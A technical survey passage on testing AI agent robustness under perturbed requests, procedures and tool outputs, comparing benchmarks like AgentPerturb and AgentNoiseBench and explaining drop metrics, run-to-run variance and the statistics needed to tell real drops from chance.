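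Two conflicting instructions are fair only if something determines which one the agent should follow. A later instruction may replace an earlier one, as when the metro user first asks for a taxi, or a company policy may outrank a customer's wish. Otherwise, the agent should ask, and a scorer that accepts only one final state rewards a lucky guess. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a mild example in which an airline passenger thinks the limit is "either one or three suitcases" and asks the agent to confirm, which it can do from the booking record. One example in AgentPerturb is harsher because it reverses a written procedure from "test before merge" to "merge before test". If the old rule appears nowhere else, the agent sees no conflict and fails by following its employer's instructions.

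The hardest case is a false tool description that nothing visible to the agent contradicts. Xu and colleagues changed a file-reading tool's description so that it falsely limited the tool to certain file types. The tool still opened every type, so it never produced an error that might expose the false description. Their rules require a false statement to be "detectable or repairable from within the episode", and this one meets that requirement only if trial and error counts as a repair.

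Trying to open a file is harmless, so the test can reasonably measure whether an agent experiments when it is stuck. If the tool deleted records or paid out money, a cautious agent would be right to believe the description, and failing the test would show good judgment. Testers should report these cases separately from renamed fields and rewordings, where a careful reader has everything needed to succeed.

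### How AgentPerturb builds its perturbations

AgentPerturb combines four targets with three types of change, which gives 12 families of perturbation. Xu and colleagues illustrate them with a single coding task.

| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | A requested time limit for stored data | An earlier, unrelated request | The wrong branch name |
| Written procedures | A required approval | An obsolete workflow beside the current one | Merging before testing |
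| Carried-over conversation | An error report needed for the diagnosis | Discussion of an unrelated project | A setting credited to the wrong module |
| Tool descriptions | A required argument | Duplicate names for one operation | `search-code` instead of `search_code` |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, first reads the clean task and chooses a target and a type of change that fit it. It then receives worked examples for that combination and writes the edit. Xu and colleagues tell it to keep every number, date and expected answer, and to match the original author's style. It must not use words such as "fake" or "benchmark", which would reveal the test, or phrases such as "double-check", which would make the agent more cautious.

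If the edit removes needed information, the pipeline then attaches the rule about asking. All other edits keep the benchmark's original scorer, which looks at the final answer or the final state of the environment, so an agent can take a different route and still succeed. Finally, a model that did not help write the edit compares the two versions. It checks that only the chosen target has changed, that the goal is the same, that at least one path to success remains and that the task still runs. A candidate that fails any check goes back for another attempt. These checks match the first four fairness conditions, and storing each finished edit as part of the task satisfies the fifth.

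One target, the earlier conversation, does not fit this design well. The model is supposed to choose a target only if the task contains that kind of information, but tasks in APEX-Agents have no earlier conversation. For these tasks, the model invents a conversation between the user and an assistant and then perturbs it. All 12 perturbed versions of a task share a single clean run, which appears to have no earlier conversation, so the agent in the perturbed run has to deal with both an added conversation and the flaw in it. Another run with the invented conversation intact would show how much of the drop in performance comes from the flaw.

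DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also one of the ten models tested, and the errors it wrote into the perturbations may be ones that it tends to notice itself. It lost only 4.4% of its score on APEX-Agents, less than any other model except Kimi-K3. But it lost 24.7% on Toolathlon, close to the average, and the related DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost more on APEX-Agents than any other model. These results don't show a clear advantage, but they don't rule one out. A different model could write a second set of perturbations to test whether the ranking changes.

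### How AgentNoiseBench works and what it found

Wang and colleagues took their types of noise from a large set of logs from people using agents. They labelled problems by hand, counted them, and kept those that were both common and disruptive to the interaction. They ended up with five types of user noise and five types of tool noise, which they illustrate with a passenger who asks how many suitcases a reservation allows.

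In the noisy versions of the request, the passenger is vaguer, is unsure between two numbers, repeats the question, drifts into questions about meals and seats, or tests the limits by asking whether one extra suitcase would be acceptable. The last two change the goal slightly because a helpful agent now has more than one question to answer. The clean tool reply is a record of an economy ticket with one bag. The noisy replies are a service outage, a record without the cabin class, a false record of a first-class ticket with three bags, a correct record with a note that passengers can often bring extra bags for free, and a correct record padded with log numbers and timestamps.

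A language model writes the noise during each run. Wang and colleagues searched for the instructions that would make this model's noise as harmful as possible while leaving the tasks solvable. In simplified notation, they looked for

θ* = argmax over θ of L(A, G(x; θ)), subject to S(G(x; θ)) = 1.

Here *x* is the message or tool reply the agent is about to read, *G* is the model that adds noise to it, and θ is the set of instructions given to *G*. *A* is a fixed reference agent, for which Wang and colleagues name o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. *L* measures how much worse the reference agent does with the noise, and *S* is 1 if the task is still solvable and 0 otherwise. During the search, Wang and colleagues revise only the instructions, repeatedly, to increase *L*. They then freeze the final version and use it for every agent they test.

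They tested 24 models, several of them both with and without extended reasoning, and ran each task four times. The tasks were 500 search questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and a quarter of the tasks in τ²-bench and VitaBench, two benchmarks with simulated users. They added only tool noise to the search questions, because these involve no conversation with a user. The table gives the average success rate over all the models and reasoning settings.

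| Tasks | Clean | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| VitaBench | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Search | 0.36 | 0.29 | not tested |

Wang and colleagues report that noise lowered scores by an average of 20.8% of the clean score. They conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. The difference is clear on τ²-bench, but on VitaBench the two kinds of noise lowered scores by almost the same amount. Noise could also change which model came first. Qwen3-Max with reasoning had the best clean score on τ²-bench, 0.87, but fell to 0.56 under tool noise, while GPT-5.2 fell from 0.81 to 0.61. Both models are now well behind the best ones, so the differences between conditions are more useful than the scores themselves.

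The finer breakdowns are less reliable. Wang and colleagues describe contradictory instructions as the most harmful type of user noise and ambiguity as fairly mild, yet in their retail tasks ambiguity did the most harm in all 17 model settings. In the airline tasks, the score for users who test the limits matches the clean score to the decimal in all 16 settings. Repeated runs vary too much for this to be a coincidence, so either the noise never reached the agents or somebody copied the clean figures. The clean scores for the delivery tasks also disagree, with o3 at 39.0 in the breakdown for user noise and 53.7 in the one for tool noise. Measured against the lower figure, redundant text in the request would have raised o3's score by 17 points.

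### Noise tuned to defeat one agent

Wang and colleagues argue that noise that disrupts a strong agent will also challenge others, and that giving every agent the same frozen instructions makes the comparison fair. But a search against o3 may find weaknesses particular to o3, which would make the test easier for other agents, except perhaps models that resemble o3.

The results show no clear sign that o3 was hurt more because the noise was tuned against it. Under tool noise on τ²-bench, o3 kept 81% of its clean score, the largest share of any model, compared with an average of about 66%. On the search questions it did slightly worse than average, keeping 76% against 80%. But o3 may be a robust model that would have lost even less to noise tuned against another agent. To find out, a tester would have to tune a separate set of instructions against each of several reference agents and check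 whether each agent does worst on its own set.

The same instructions also produce different noise for different agents. The noise model rewrites whatever the agent is about to read, and agents that make different calls read different replies. One agent may get a false baggage allowance while another gets a false departure time that doesn't affect the answer. Averaging over many tasks partly reduces these differences. A tester could also save the noisy replies and ask people to check how many tasks were still solvable for each agent.

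The search makes this check especially important because the surest way to make the reference agent fail is to make the task impossible, and only the solvability test *S* prevents that. If *S* sometimes passes an impossible task, the search will tend to select instructions that exploit those mistakes. This could happen with the false record of three bags. An agent that reports the recorded number gives the wrong answer, and it can do better only if another lookup or another source still shows one bag.

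### Severity

Testers often want to know how performance changes as conditions get worse, so they need a scale of severity. The simplest scale measures how much the tester changed, as the strength scores in ToolRobustBench do. But a larger change can be easier for an agent to handle. For example, a complete outage can be easier to recognise than a reply with old or partial data.

Xu and colleagues found the same mismatch in edits to tool descriptions. Rewriting one tool's description lowered the score of Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High model by 21 points, while removing a tool lowered it by only 5, probably because a missing tool is easy to notice and work around. They tested only 19 edits of each kind, on different mixes of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

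The failure rate is the natural scale for execution faults. Chen and colleagues describe their 40% rate as a deliberately severe stress test, and repeated the experiment with rates down to 5%. Their method for improving recovery, which combines extra training with notes about which tools can replace each other, raised success by 9 to 22 points, depending on the failure rate. A benefit measured under severe conditions therefore may not carry over to a service that rarely fails. Timing also matters, since Wang and colleagues found that for most models, noise in the middle of a run did more damage than noise near the beginning or end.

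Reporting the size of the edit, along with the results of people who work from the same material, is more informative than defining severity by how many agents fail. That definition would make it circular to find that agents do worse on severe perturbations. If people also fail, the perturbation may be severe, but it is probably not a fair test of the agent.

### Realism

A perturbation can meet all five conditions and still never occur in practice. Zhou and colleagues address this by linking each of their 22 types to a bug report on GitHub or to published research. When they reread every report, they found that two they had considered strong evidence described something else, in one case a bug in a scorer, and they replaced both. They acknowledge that four types still have only indirect support.

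A bug report shows that something went wrong at least once, but not how often, and a perturbation may resemble the bug it is based on only loosely. The timeout perturbation is based on a report about LangChain, a popular library for building agents. The library set no time limit by default, so an agent could wait forever for a slow tool. In the benchmark, the agent receives a clear message that the tool has timed out. Similarly, the credentials error is based on a report of a silent failure, but in the benchmark the agent receives an error message. Both perturbations therefore test how agents respond to error messages that the original bugs did not produce.

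Usage logs give better evidence of how often a problem occurs. AgentNoiseBench takes its types of problem from such logs, but it then searches for the most harmful wording, which makes the noise less like what ordinary users and tools produce. Because this search determines how severe the problems are, the 20.8% drop is not an estimate of the drop in everyday use. To estimate that, a tester would need to sample real problems in proportion to how often they occur.

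In real use, agents also get requests that nobody can complete. A test that allows only recoverable tasks cannot measure whether an agent recognizes when to stop. Testers can include impossible tasks if the scorer gives credit for reporting that the task is impossible, and if they keep those results separate from the drop in score on tasks the agent could have finished.

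## Measuring a drop and telling it from chance

After running all the matched pairs, the tester has two sets of successes and failures from which to measure the drop. Common formulas for this can rank the same agents differently. The tester also needs to know whether the drop is larger than the difference that two sets of clean runs would have shown. Running each task once per condition is not enough to tell.

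### Formulas for a drop

In the table, *C* is the success rate on clean tasks and *P* is the success rate under perturbation.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | *C* − *P* | How many more tasks in a hundred fail |
| Relative drop | 100(*C* − *P*)/*C* | The percentage of its clean score that the agent loses |
| Capped ratio | min(*P*/*C*, 1) | The share of its clean score that the agent keeps, at most 1 |
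| Worst case | For each task, the lowest result under any perturbation, averaged over tasks | The share of tasks that survive every perturbation |
| pass^k under perturbation | pass^k for each perturbed task, averaged over tasks | How often all *k* runs of a perturbed task succeed |

Xu and colleagues report relative drops for AgentPerturb. The results here cover four of their ten models on Toolathlon. Each model ran 25 tasks, once without perturbation and once under each of 12 perturbations.

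| Model | Clean | Perturbed | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 12.0 | 7.1 | 4.9 points | 40.8% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 16.0 | 8.3 | 7.7 points | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.0 | 24.1 | 7.9 points | 24.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 9.0 points | 28.1% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Hunyuan-3-High have almost the same absolute drop, but Hunyuan-3-High loses about twice as large a share of its score. The choice between absolute and relative drop also changes the ranking of all ten models. Qwen3.8-Max is the third most robust by absolute drop but eighth by relative drop, while Kimi-K3 rises from last to sixth.

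A company that wants to know how many more refunds will go wrong needs the absolute drop. Xu and colleagues prefer the relative drop because a weak model's score cannot fall far. Qwen3.8-Max, for example, could not have lost more than 12 points. But the relative drop is unstable when the clean score is small. Hunyuan-3-High's clean score of 16.0 is four successes in 25 tasks. With one more clean success, its relative drop would have been 58.5%, and with one fewer it would have been 30.8%. It is best to publish both *C* and *P*, so that readers can calculate either drop.

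*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey, pairs the average success over all perturbations with the worst case. The worst case suits a buyer who cannot choose which perturbation will occur, but it is very sensitive to chance. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its runs of every task, and 12 perturbations have no effect on it. With one run per perturbation, it will pass all 12 versions of a task only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). The apparent drop from 90% to 28% occurs because the agent had 12 chances to fail instead of one. A fair comparison would be between the worst of 12 perturbed runs and the worst of 12 clean runs.

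Rabanser and colleagues use the capped ratio, which keeps robustness scores between 0 and 1 but introduces a bias. Suppose an agent takes the same clean test twice and happens to score 80% and 60%. If the tester labels the 80% run "clean" and the 60% run "perturbed", the ratio is 0.75. With the labels swapped, it is 1.33, which the cap reduces to 1. The average of 0.75 and 1 is 0.875, so the agent seems to lose an eighth of its score on average, even though neither run was perturbed.

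More runs make the bias smaller. If an agent solves each task 70% of the time and the perturbation has no effect, the capped ratio still averages about 0.93 with 25 tasks and one run per condition. With 26 tasks and five runs per condition, roughly the size of the rewording test that Rabanser and colleagues ran on τ-bench, it averages about 0.97. They found that most models score near the maximum for handling faults and changed tool formats, where a ratio of 0.97 may mean no loss. A tester can check for this by computing the capped ratio between two sets of clean runs.

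Gupta combines pass^k with perturbations in a function *R*(*k*, ε, λ), where ε is the strength of the rewording and λ is the intensity of the injected faults. The strongest rewording lowered the single-run success rate from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) to 88.1% (141 of 160). The 160 runs covered only 20 tasks, and *k* went no higher than 2.

The value of *k* affects how large a drop looks. If an agent's success rate on each run falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the drop is 10 points for a single run, 22 points for pass^3 and less than one point for pass@3. A drop in pass^k therefore means little unless the tester states *k*.

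### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Both measures depend on the agent's true success probability, which a tester can only estimate. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, use the standard method, which is to count combinations of runs. If a task succeeded in *c* of *m* runs, then

pass@k = 1 − (*m* − *c* choose *k*)/(*m* choose *k*) and pass^k = (*c* choose *k*)/(*m* choose *k*),

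where "*m* choose *k*" is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *m*.

If an agent succeeds at a task in 7 of 10 runs, pass@1 is 0.70. There are 45 ways to pick two of the runs. Three of these pairs contain only failures, so the other 42 contain at least one success and pass@2 is 42/45, or 0.93. Only successes appear in 21 pairs, so pass^2 is 21/45, or 0.47. Squaring 0.7 would give 0.49 for pass^2. Squaring an estimate gives a result that is slightly too high on average, because it magnifies overestimates more than underestimates.

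The tester has to estimate the chance that all runs succeed, or that at least one does, for each task separately and then average over tasks. In the runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, a coding agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If every task had had a 34.4% chance of being solved, all five runs would have succeeded on 0.5% of tasks, and at least one on 88%. The measured figures were 15.5% and 52.9%, because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

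### Why identical runs differ

Many testers set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the highest-scoring *token* (a word or part of a word). In principle this makes every run identical, but the scores can vary slightly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the additions can change a sum. For example, on a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s first and then adding 1,000 gives 1,010.

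A model computes its scores through a very large number of additions, which the hardware divides among many processors. How it divides them can depend on how many other users' requests the server is handling in the same batch. Rabanser and colleagues list rounding order, batch size and the scheduling of work on the chip among the reasons runs can differ at temperature 0. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference in rounding can decide which one the model picks. Tools add further variation, for example when a reply arrives just before a time limit in one run and just after it in another. Some reasoning models do not let the user set the temperature.

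Using the same random seed for the clean and perturbed runs does not solve the problem, because the runs may still follow different paths (Zhang, 2026, *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*). Once the perturbation has changed the text, the same random numbers may lead to different choices.

For a single tool call, the variation between repeated runs can be very small. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) sent 150 function-calling requests to three models ten times each at temperature 0. Depending on the model, 0.7% to 2.7% of the requests switched between success and failure at least once. Longer tasks vary more. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development agents, 11.5% of 980 tasks changed result between two runs of the model M2.7 at temperature 0, and 12.7% of 820 tasks changed for GLM-5. The two tests also used different models, so length may not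 be the only cause.

Small differences tend to grow over a long trajectory because each action changes what the agent reads next. Bjarnason and colleagues traced an example in two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The task was to add a method to the `Paginator` class in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were the same, but then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file whose location it had assumed, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the code. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

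### Sixty thousand runs of one benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much this matters for benchmark scores. They used the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported problem in a software project and automated tests check the fix. They ran three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) in two scaffolds, at each model's recommended temperature and at 0, for a total of 12 configurations. Running each configuration ten times produced 60,000 trajectories.

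Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For instance, DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold averaged 31.4%, but single runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. Someone comparing the lowest run with the highest could have reported a gain of 3.6 points for an agent that had not changed.

Setting the temperature to 0 instead of the recommended value never reduced the spread of scores. The standard deviation over the ten runs, which measures their typical distance from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a tester who chose it for repeatability would have measured a much weaker agent.

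Trajectories typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the median first difference between two runs was at the fifth token with the recommended temperature and at the 56th with temperature 0.

These models are well behind the best agents of late 2026, and all the tasks involve programming. But Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents often fail on repeat attempts at tasks they can solve. They tested general assistant and customer-service tasks with models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Bjarnason and colleagues left out scaffolds that shorten or summarise long conversations, so they could not measure whether doing so adds variation.

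Many robustness tests have far fewer than 500 tasks, and chance affects the score more in a small test. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would be 6.7 points on 25 tasks of the same kind.

### How chance produces failures

Suppose an agent solves a task 70% of the time, and a perturbation makes no difference. A matched pair then has four possible results.

| | Perturbed run succeeds | Perturbed run fails |
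|---|---|---|
| **Clean run succeeds** | 49% | 21% |
| **Clean run fails** | 21% | 9% |

In 21% of pairs, the clean run succeeds and the perturbed run fails. In an equally large group, the clean run fails and the perturbed run succeeds, which is evidence that the perturbation did nothing. Someone who read only the first group could easily conclude that the perturbation caused each failure. More generally, Zhang points out that counts of changed pairs do not give the share of tasks that a change has made harder.

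Testers cannot simply subtract the 21%, because the share of pairs that change by chance depends on how consistently the agent solves each task. An agent that always solves seven tasks in ten and never solves the other three also scores 70%, but none of its pairs will change by chance. Most agents fall somewhere in between. *After the Fix* (2026) compared ways of giving agents past experience by running each of 100 tasks once per condition, and it acknowledges that repeated runs would be needed to separate lasting gains from random variation.

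The problem gets worse if the tester perturbs only the tasks that the agent solved in the clean run, on the grounds that its score cannot drop on the others. If the agent solves each task 70% of the time, the selected tasks have a clean score of 100% but will score about 70% when run again, so a perturbation with no effect will appear to lower the score by 30 points. The tester can avoid this by running the selected tasks again without the perturbation and using the new results as the clean score.

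### Controls

Rerunning an agent under the same conditions shows how often its results change by chance. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a study of robot control, uses such a rerun as a placebo. It measures the share of successful runs that become failures under an intervention, then subtracts the share that become failures when the robot tries again without it. The same subtraction works for a perturbation. If 30% of clean successes fail under the perturbation and 22% fail in a clean rerun, the perturbation accounts for about 8 of those 30 percentage points.

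*WatchPoint* compared agents with and without a simulated user who comes in only after the first attempt has failed. The setup for first attempts was therefore the same in both conditions, which provided a clean rerun with almost no extra work, and any difference between them was noise. For one project, the share of tasks solved on the first attempt fell from 60% to 25% between the two conditions.

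Success rates can also drift over time. The robot study ran the same code on the same 324 cases in eleven rounds. Its success rate varied by 14.5 points, whereas chance alone would have produced a range of about 9 points or somewhat more. The study did not find the cause. Such drift is another reason to alternate clean and perturbed runs.

Another control is a harmless edit, such as adding blank space, which shows how much the agent reacts to any change in the text rather than to the change under study. Chen and colleagues tried four such edits, including collapsing the blank space in a request and adding a label around it. Average scores barely moved, but the edits changed which requests succeeded. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, two of the versions differed in 32 of 750 matched calls. One version did better in 20 of these and the other in 12, so their averages were only about one point apart. When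 the researchers sent each of 150 requests to the same model ten times without changing it, the result varied for only 4.

The right control depends on the claim. To show that renaming a tool hurts the agent, a tester needs to compare the results with repeated runs under the original name. If the claim is that the new name itself causes the drop, the tester should also compare the renaming with a harmless edit that leaves the name alone. Any drop from the harmless edit is also a weakness, since users and developers make such edits all the time, and subtracting it would hide that weakness.

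Controls require extra runs, so some testers repeat only the baseline. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each baseline three times, then compared single runs of its modified agents with the variation among the baseline runs. This method assumes that the change being tested does not make results more variable, an assumption the researchers checked for their own changes. Random tool faults are likely to break this assumption because they add variation of their own.

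### Paired tests and resampling

When clean and perturbed runs on the same tasks are scored as success or failure, the usual test is *McNemar's test*. It counts only the pairs of runs whose results differ. If the perturbation has no effect, each of these pairs is equally likely to be a loss (the clean run succeeds and the perturbed run fails) or a gain (the reverse). The test calculates the probability that a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur by chance. This probability is the *p-value*, and researchers commonly call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

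Suppose an agent attempts 25 tasks, loses six and gains none. Its score falls by 24 points, and the p-value is 0.03. If it loses eight tasks and gains two, the score also falls by 24 points, but the p-value is 0.11. *NeutronGym* (2026), which tests agents on designing scientific instruments, therefore reports the number of changed pairs along with the p-value. It calculates the p-value exactly because the common approximation is unreliable when few pairs change. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether agents respect permissions, reports how far the changes cancel out, on a scale from 0 (all in one direction) to 0.5 (as many gains as losses).

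McNemar's test needs independent pairs, but several runs of one task are not independent, because a hard task is hard every time. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which measures unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, deals with this by treating the task as the unit. It has 200 tasks in two versions each, and runs every version three times. For each task, it averages the three results for each version and takes the difference. Then it draws 200 tasks at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping all six runs of a task together, and computes the average difference. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form a confidence interval. This resampling, called a *bootstrap*, becomes less reliable with very few units. Jarmak cites an experiment in which it gave false alarms about 10% of the time instead of 5% when there were fewer than ten runs.

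*ParanoiaEval* also uses the Holm correction to account for testing eight agent configurations at once. Without a correction, a tester who checks 12 perturbations that have no effect, for example, using independent tests at the 0.05 level, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. For those 12 tests, the Holm correction would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/12, the next smallest to be below 0.05/11, and so on.

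In Jarmak's example of repeated testing, one configuration of a coding agent first led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, with much of the gap coming from a lead of 0.300 on a single task. After three runs per configuration on the same five tasks, the lead was 0.0035, with a confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. The two configurations scored the same on the task that had contributed much of the original gap.

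### How many runs

A power calculation, done before the experiment, estimates how many runs a tester needs to detect a drop of a given size. Bjarnason and colleagues use the formula

*n* ≥ 2((1.96 + 0.84)σ/Δ)²,

where *n* is the number of full runs of the benchmark in each condition, σ is the standard deviation of the score from one run to the next, and Δ is the drop to detect. The value 1.96 accepts a false alarm 5% of the time, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size Δ.

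| Tasks | σ | Drop to detect | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 points | 1 point | 36 |
| 500 | 1.5 points | 2 points | 9 |
| 500 | 1.5 points | 5 points | 2 |
| 25 | 6.7 points | 5 points | 29 |
| 25 | 6.7 points | 10 points | 8 |

The rows for 500 tasks are from Bjarnason and colleagues. The other two rows apply the same formula to 25 tasks with similar randomness. A tester should measure σ on the actual tasks, because it varies between agents and benchmarks.

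Extra runs make the result more precise only for the tasks in the test. To find out whether the agent's score would drop as much on other tasks, the tester needs more tasks. Even a thousand runs of the metro task would reveal little about how the agent handles refunds.

A small test will often miss a real drop, so "no significant difference" does not show that the agent is robust. When a small test does find a significant drop, it tends to overestimate the drop's size, because only unusually large estimates reach significance. *SudoBench* therefore marks results that are significant but smaller than the effect its sample could reliably detect.

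*AgentAssay* (2026) describes a method for testing agents after an update. An agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is above a threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise gets an inconclusive verdict. With a threshold of 85%, an agent that succeeds on 90% of 200 runs passes, because the interval is 85.3% to 93.5%. In an example with 50 runs, the interval starts at 78.9% and the verdict is inconclusive. A company could apply the same rule to a drop in success rate by deciding in advance how large a drop it can accept and releasing the agent only if the whole confidence interval for the drop is below that limit.

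### What 25 tasks and one run per condition can show

In the simplest design, an agent attempts 25 tasks once clean and once under a single perturbation. If it has a 70% chance of solving each task in both conditions, the measured drop has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 13 points. A drop of 16 points or more occurs by chance about one time in seven. McNemar's test cannot reach the 0.05 level unless the outcomes of at least six tasks differ between conditions, so the smallest drop that could be significant is 24 points, which is too large for the design to detect a moderate weakness.

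Xu and colleagues have more data, with 12 perturbed runs per task. But all 12 are compared with a single clean run, so the clean score still depends on 25 runs. For the same agent, the standard deviation of the overall drop only falls to 9.5 points. For an agent whose results vary as much as those in the SWE-Bench-Verified study, it would be about 7 points.

Chance is very unlikely to explain some of their results. All ten models lost points on both APEX-Agents and Toolathlon. If the perturbations had no effect, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and the probability of all 20 falling would be roughly one in a million. Models therefore scored lower on perturbed tasks on average, although part of the loss may come from the conversations the researchers added to some of those tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 41-point fall on APEX-Agents is more than four standard deviations, which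 is also far too large to be luck.

The detailed rankings are unreliable. On APEX-Agents, Kimi-K3 lost 1.0 point, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 3.7 and GPT-5.6-Sol 4.9, and their order could easily change in another set of runs. No model lost more than 9.0 points on Toolathlon, so none of the ten drops there is convincing on its own. The relative drops of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Hunyuan-3-High differ by almost a factor of two, but the data are insufficient to establish which model is more robust. Xu and colleagues report that more capable models tended to lose less, but with ten models this trend was not statistically significant.

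Comparisons between perturbations use the same clean runs, so any luck in those runs cancels out. But they also use few perturbed runs. For Hunyuan-3-High, the gap between rewriting a tool's description and removing a tool is a net loss of four runs versus one.

The 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded clean and failed under perturbation need similar care. Twenty of them are from Toolathlon, where the model solved seven tasks in the clean runs. Its overall loss there is also about 20 runs, so almost no pairs went from failure to success. These 20 failures are not independent, because they belong to at most seven tasks and those from the same task share a clean run. If they were independent, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance would be about one in a million. But if the perturbations did nothing, each task's clean run would be just one of 13 equivalent runs, and the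 only evidence would be that the clean runs succeeded on all seven tasks. The probability of this is between about 3% and 18%, depending on how the failures are spread over the tasks. The trajectories can still show how the model fails, but some of those failures might also have happened without a perturbation.

Dividing the same 13 runs per task more evenly would have made the estimate of the overall drop more precise. With six clean and seven perturbed runs instead of one and 12, the standard deviation of the measured drop would fall from 9.5 points to 5.1 for the agent that solves every task 70% of the time. However, each task could then have only seven of the 12 perturbations, so the researchers would have to rotate them across tasks.

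## Changing the request, the instructions and the tool descriptions

Three 2026 studies changed what agents read before they act, and their results differ on how much the wording of a request matters. They also used very different agents and tasks.

| | AgentPerturb | Princeton reliability study | AgentRobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 25 from APEX-Agents and 25 from Toolathlon | 165 from GAIA and 26 from τ-bench | 199 single-turn tasks from five older benchmarks |
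| Models | Ten, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 15, released between early 2024 and mid-2026 | 21, nearly all small open models |
| What changes | The request, written procedures, earlier conversation or tool descriptions | The wording of the request, data formats, tool faults | Wording, the list of tools, claims about cost and speed, an error on the first call |
| Runs per task | One clean, 12 perturbed | Five clean, five reworded, plus runs with faults and new formats | One clean, up to 22 perturbed |

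Rabanser and colleagues carried out the Princeton study, and Zhou and colleagues built AgentRobustBench. *When Simulation Lies*, an abstract on the ICML website, describes the same benchmark under the name RobustBench-TC.

### What ten models lost

AgentPerturb tests the most recent models and has some of the longest tasks. APEX-Agents gives partial credit for professional work that is partly right. Toolathlon has the agent work across several software applications and scores each task as a success or failure. The table lists the models by their score on a general capability index from the company Artificial Analysis.

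| Model | Index | APEX-Agents, clean then perturbed | Relative loss | Toolathlon, clean then perturbed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0, 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0, 28.3 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5, 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0, 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0, 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0, 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0, 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0, 7.1 | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0, 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0, 24.1 | 24.7% |
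| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0, 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0, 7.1 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0, 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0, 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0, 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0, 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0, 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0, 8.3 | 48.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0, 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0, 18.7 | 22.1% |

The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%. These percentages compare two averages, so models with high clean scores count for more. If every model counts equally, the losses are 21.6% and 29.9%. The relative loss is larger on Toolathlon in both calculations, but the loss in points is less than half that on APEX-Agents, 6.6 against 15.3.

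Xu and colleagues conclude that a model's clean score does not show how robust it is. For example, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on clean APEX-Agents tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max's score fell almost three times as much under perturbation. The gap between their perturbed scores is too large to attribute to chance, but each model had only 25 clean runs, so their clean performance may not really have been equal.

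GPT-5.6-Sol's clean Toolathlon score in the table is 34.0, but with 25 tasks scored pass or fail, it should be a multiple of 4. If the true score were 32 or 36, the model's relative loss would be 7% or 18%, respectively.

### Different weak points on each benchmark

Five of the ten models have separate scores for all 12 kinds of perturbation on both benchmarks: the two DeepSeek models, the two Kimi models and Qwen3.8-Max. On APEX-Agents, these models' scores fell most when the written procedures changed, and redundant text did more harm overall than missing or false information. False procedures did the most damage of any single kind, but only slightly more than several others. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other kind.

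Each of these results averages 125 runs on 25 tasks, which is too few to rank perturbations that lowered scores by similar amounts. The single large effect on Toolathlon is more believable. The edit behind it might remove an essential fact, the required output format, the working directory or a hint about which tools to use. Scoring may also contribute to the difference between the benchmarks, because Toolathlon gives no credit to an agent that guesses a missing detail wrongly and gets everything else right, whereas APEX-Agents can give partial credit.

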